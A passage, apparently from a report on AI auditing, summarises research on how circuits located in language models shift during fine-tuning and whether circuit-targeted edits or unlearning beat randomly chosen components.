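
Suppose an auditor does find the right part of a model. The developer may then train the model further, and the part may no longer do the same job. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through fine-tuning in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each connection, they measured its effect I on the output by patching it, then added up the changes:

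distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|.

If one connection's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance is 1.3, even if the model does the task equally well before and after.

Circuits moved in every task, even when the researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly from the start. Attention parts generally moved much more than MLP parts. On a task of repeating earlier text, for example, attention parts moved 1.65 on the paper's scale and MLP parts moved 0.84. On a test of facts, the distances were 1.15 and 0.46. Some of this apparent movement may be measurement error. For the repetition task, the rankings of attention connections from two random samples of the data had a correlation of only 0.66, so the method might report some change in an unchanged model.

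Chen and colleagues also tested whether locating a circuit helps to update a model without damaging its other abilities. They located 800 important components and fine-tuned only those. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but no better than fine-tuning 800 components chosen at random in the same proportions, so the benefit probably came from training fewer weights.

The random comparison shows that an edit may appear successful even if the auditor's map contributed nothing. In a further test on arithmetic, the researchers fine-tuned the model once, located the circuit in the result, and used that location to guide a new run from the original model, which gave substantially better results. So the problem was that the original map had picked out the wrong parts for a model that was about to change, rather than the behaviour simply being too spread out to target.

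The map was slightly more useful for removing biology knowledge, which depends more on MLP layers. The model answered 73.6% of questions about the unwanted biology incorrectly with located components and 71.6% with random ones. It also kept a little more of its other knowledge with the located components. When the researchers tried to remove the ability to repeat earlier text, the error rates were 95.5% with located components and 95.2% with random ones.

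These experiments concern circuits that researchers located in trained models, not interfaces that developers built in from the start. Other tools may also work better after a model is updated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written explanations usually carried over to further-trained versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. To check, an auditor could repeat the original tests of necessity and side effects after each update and compare the results with those for random parts of the same size.
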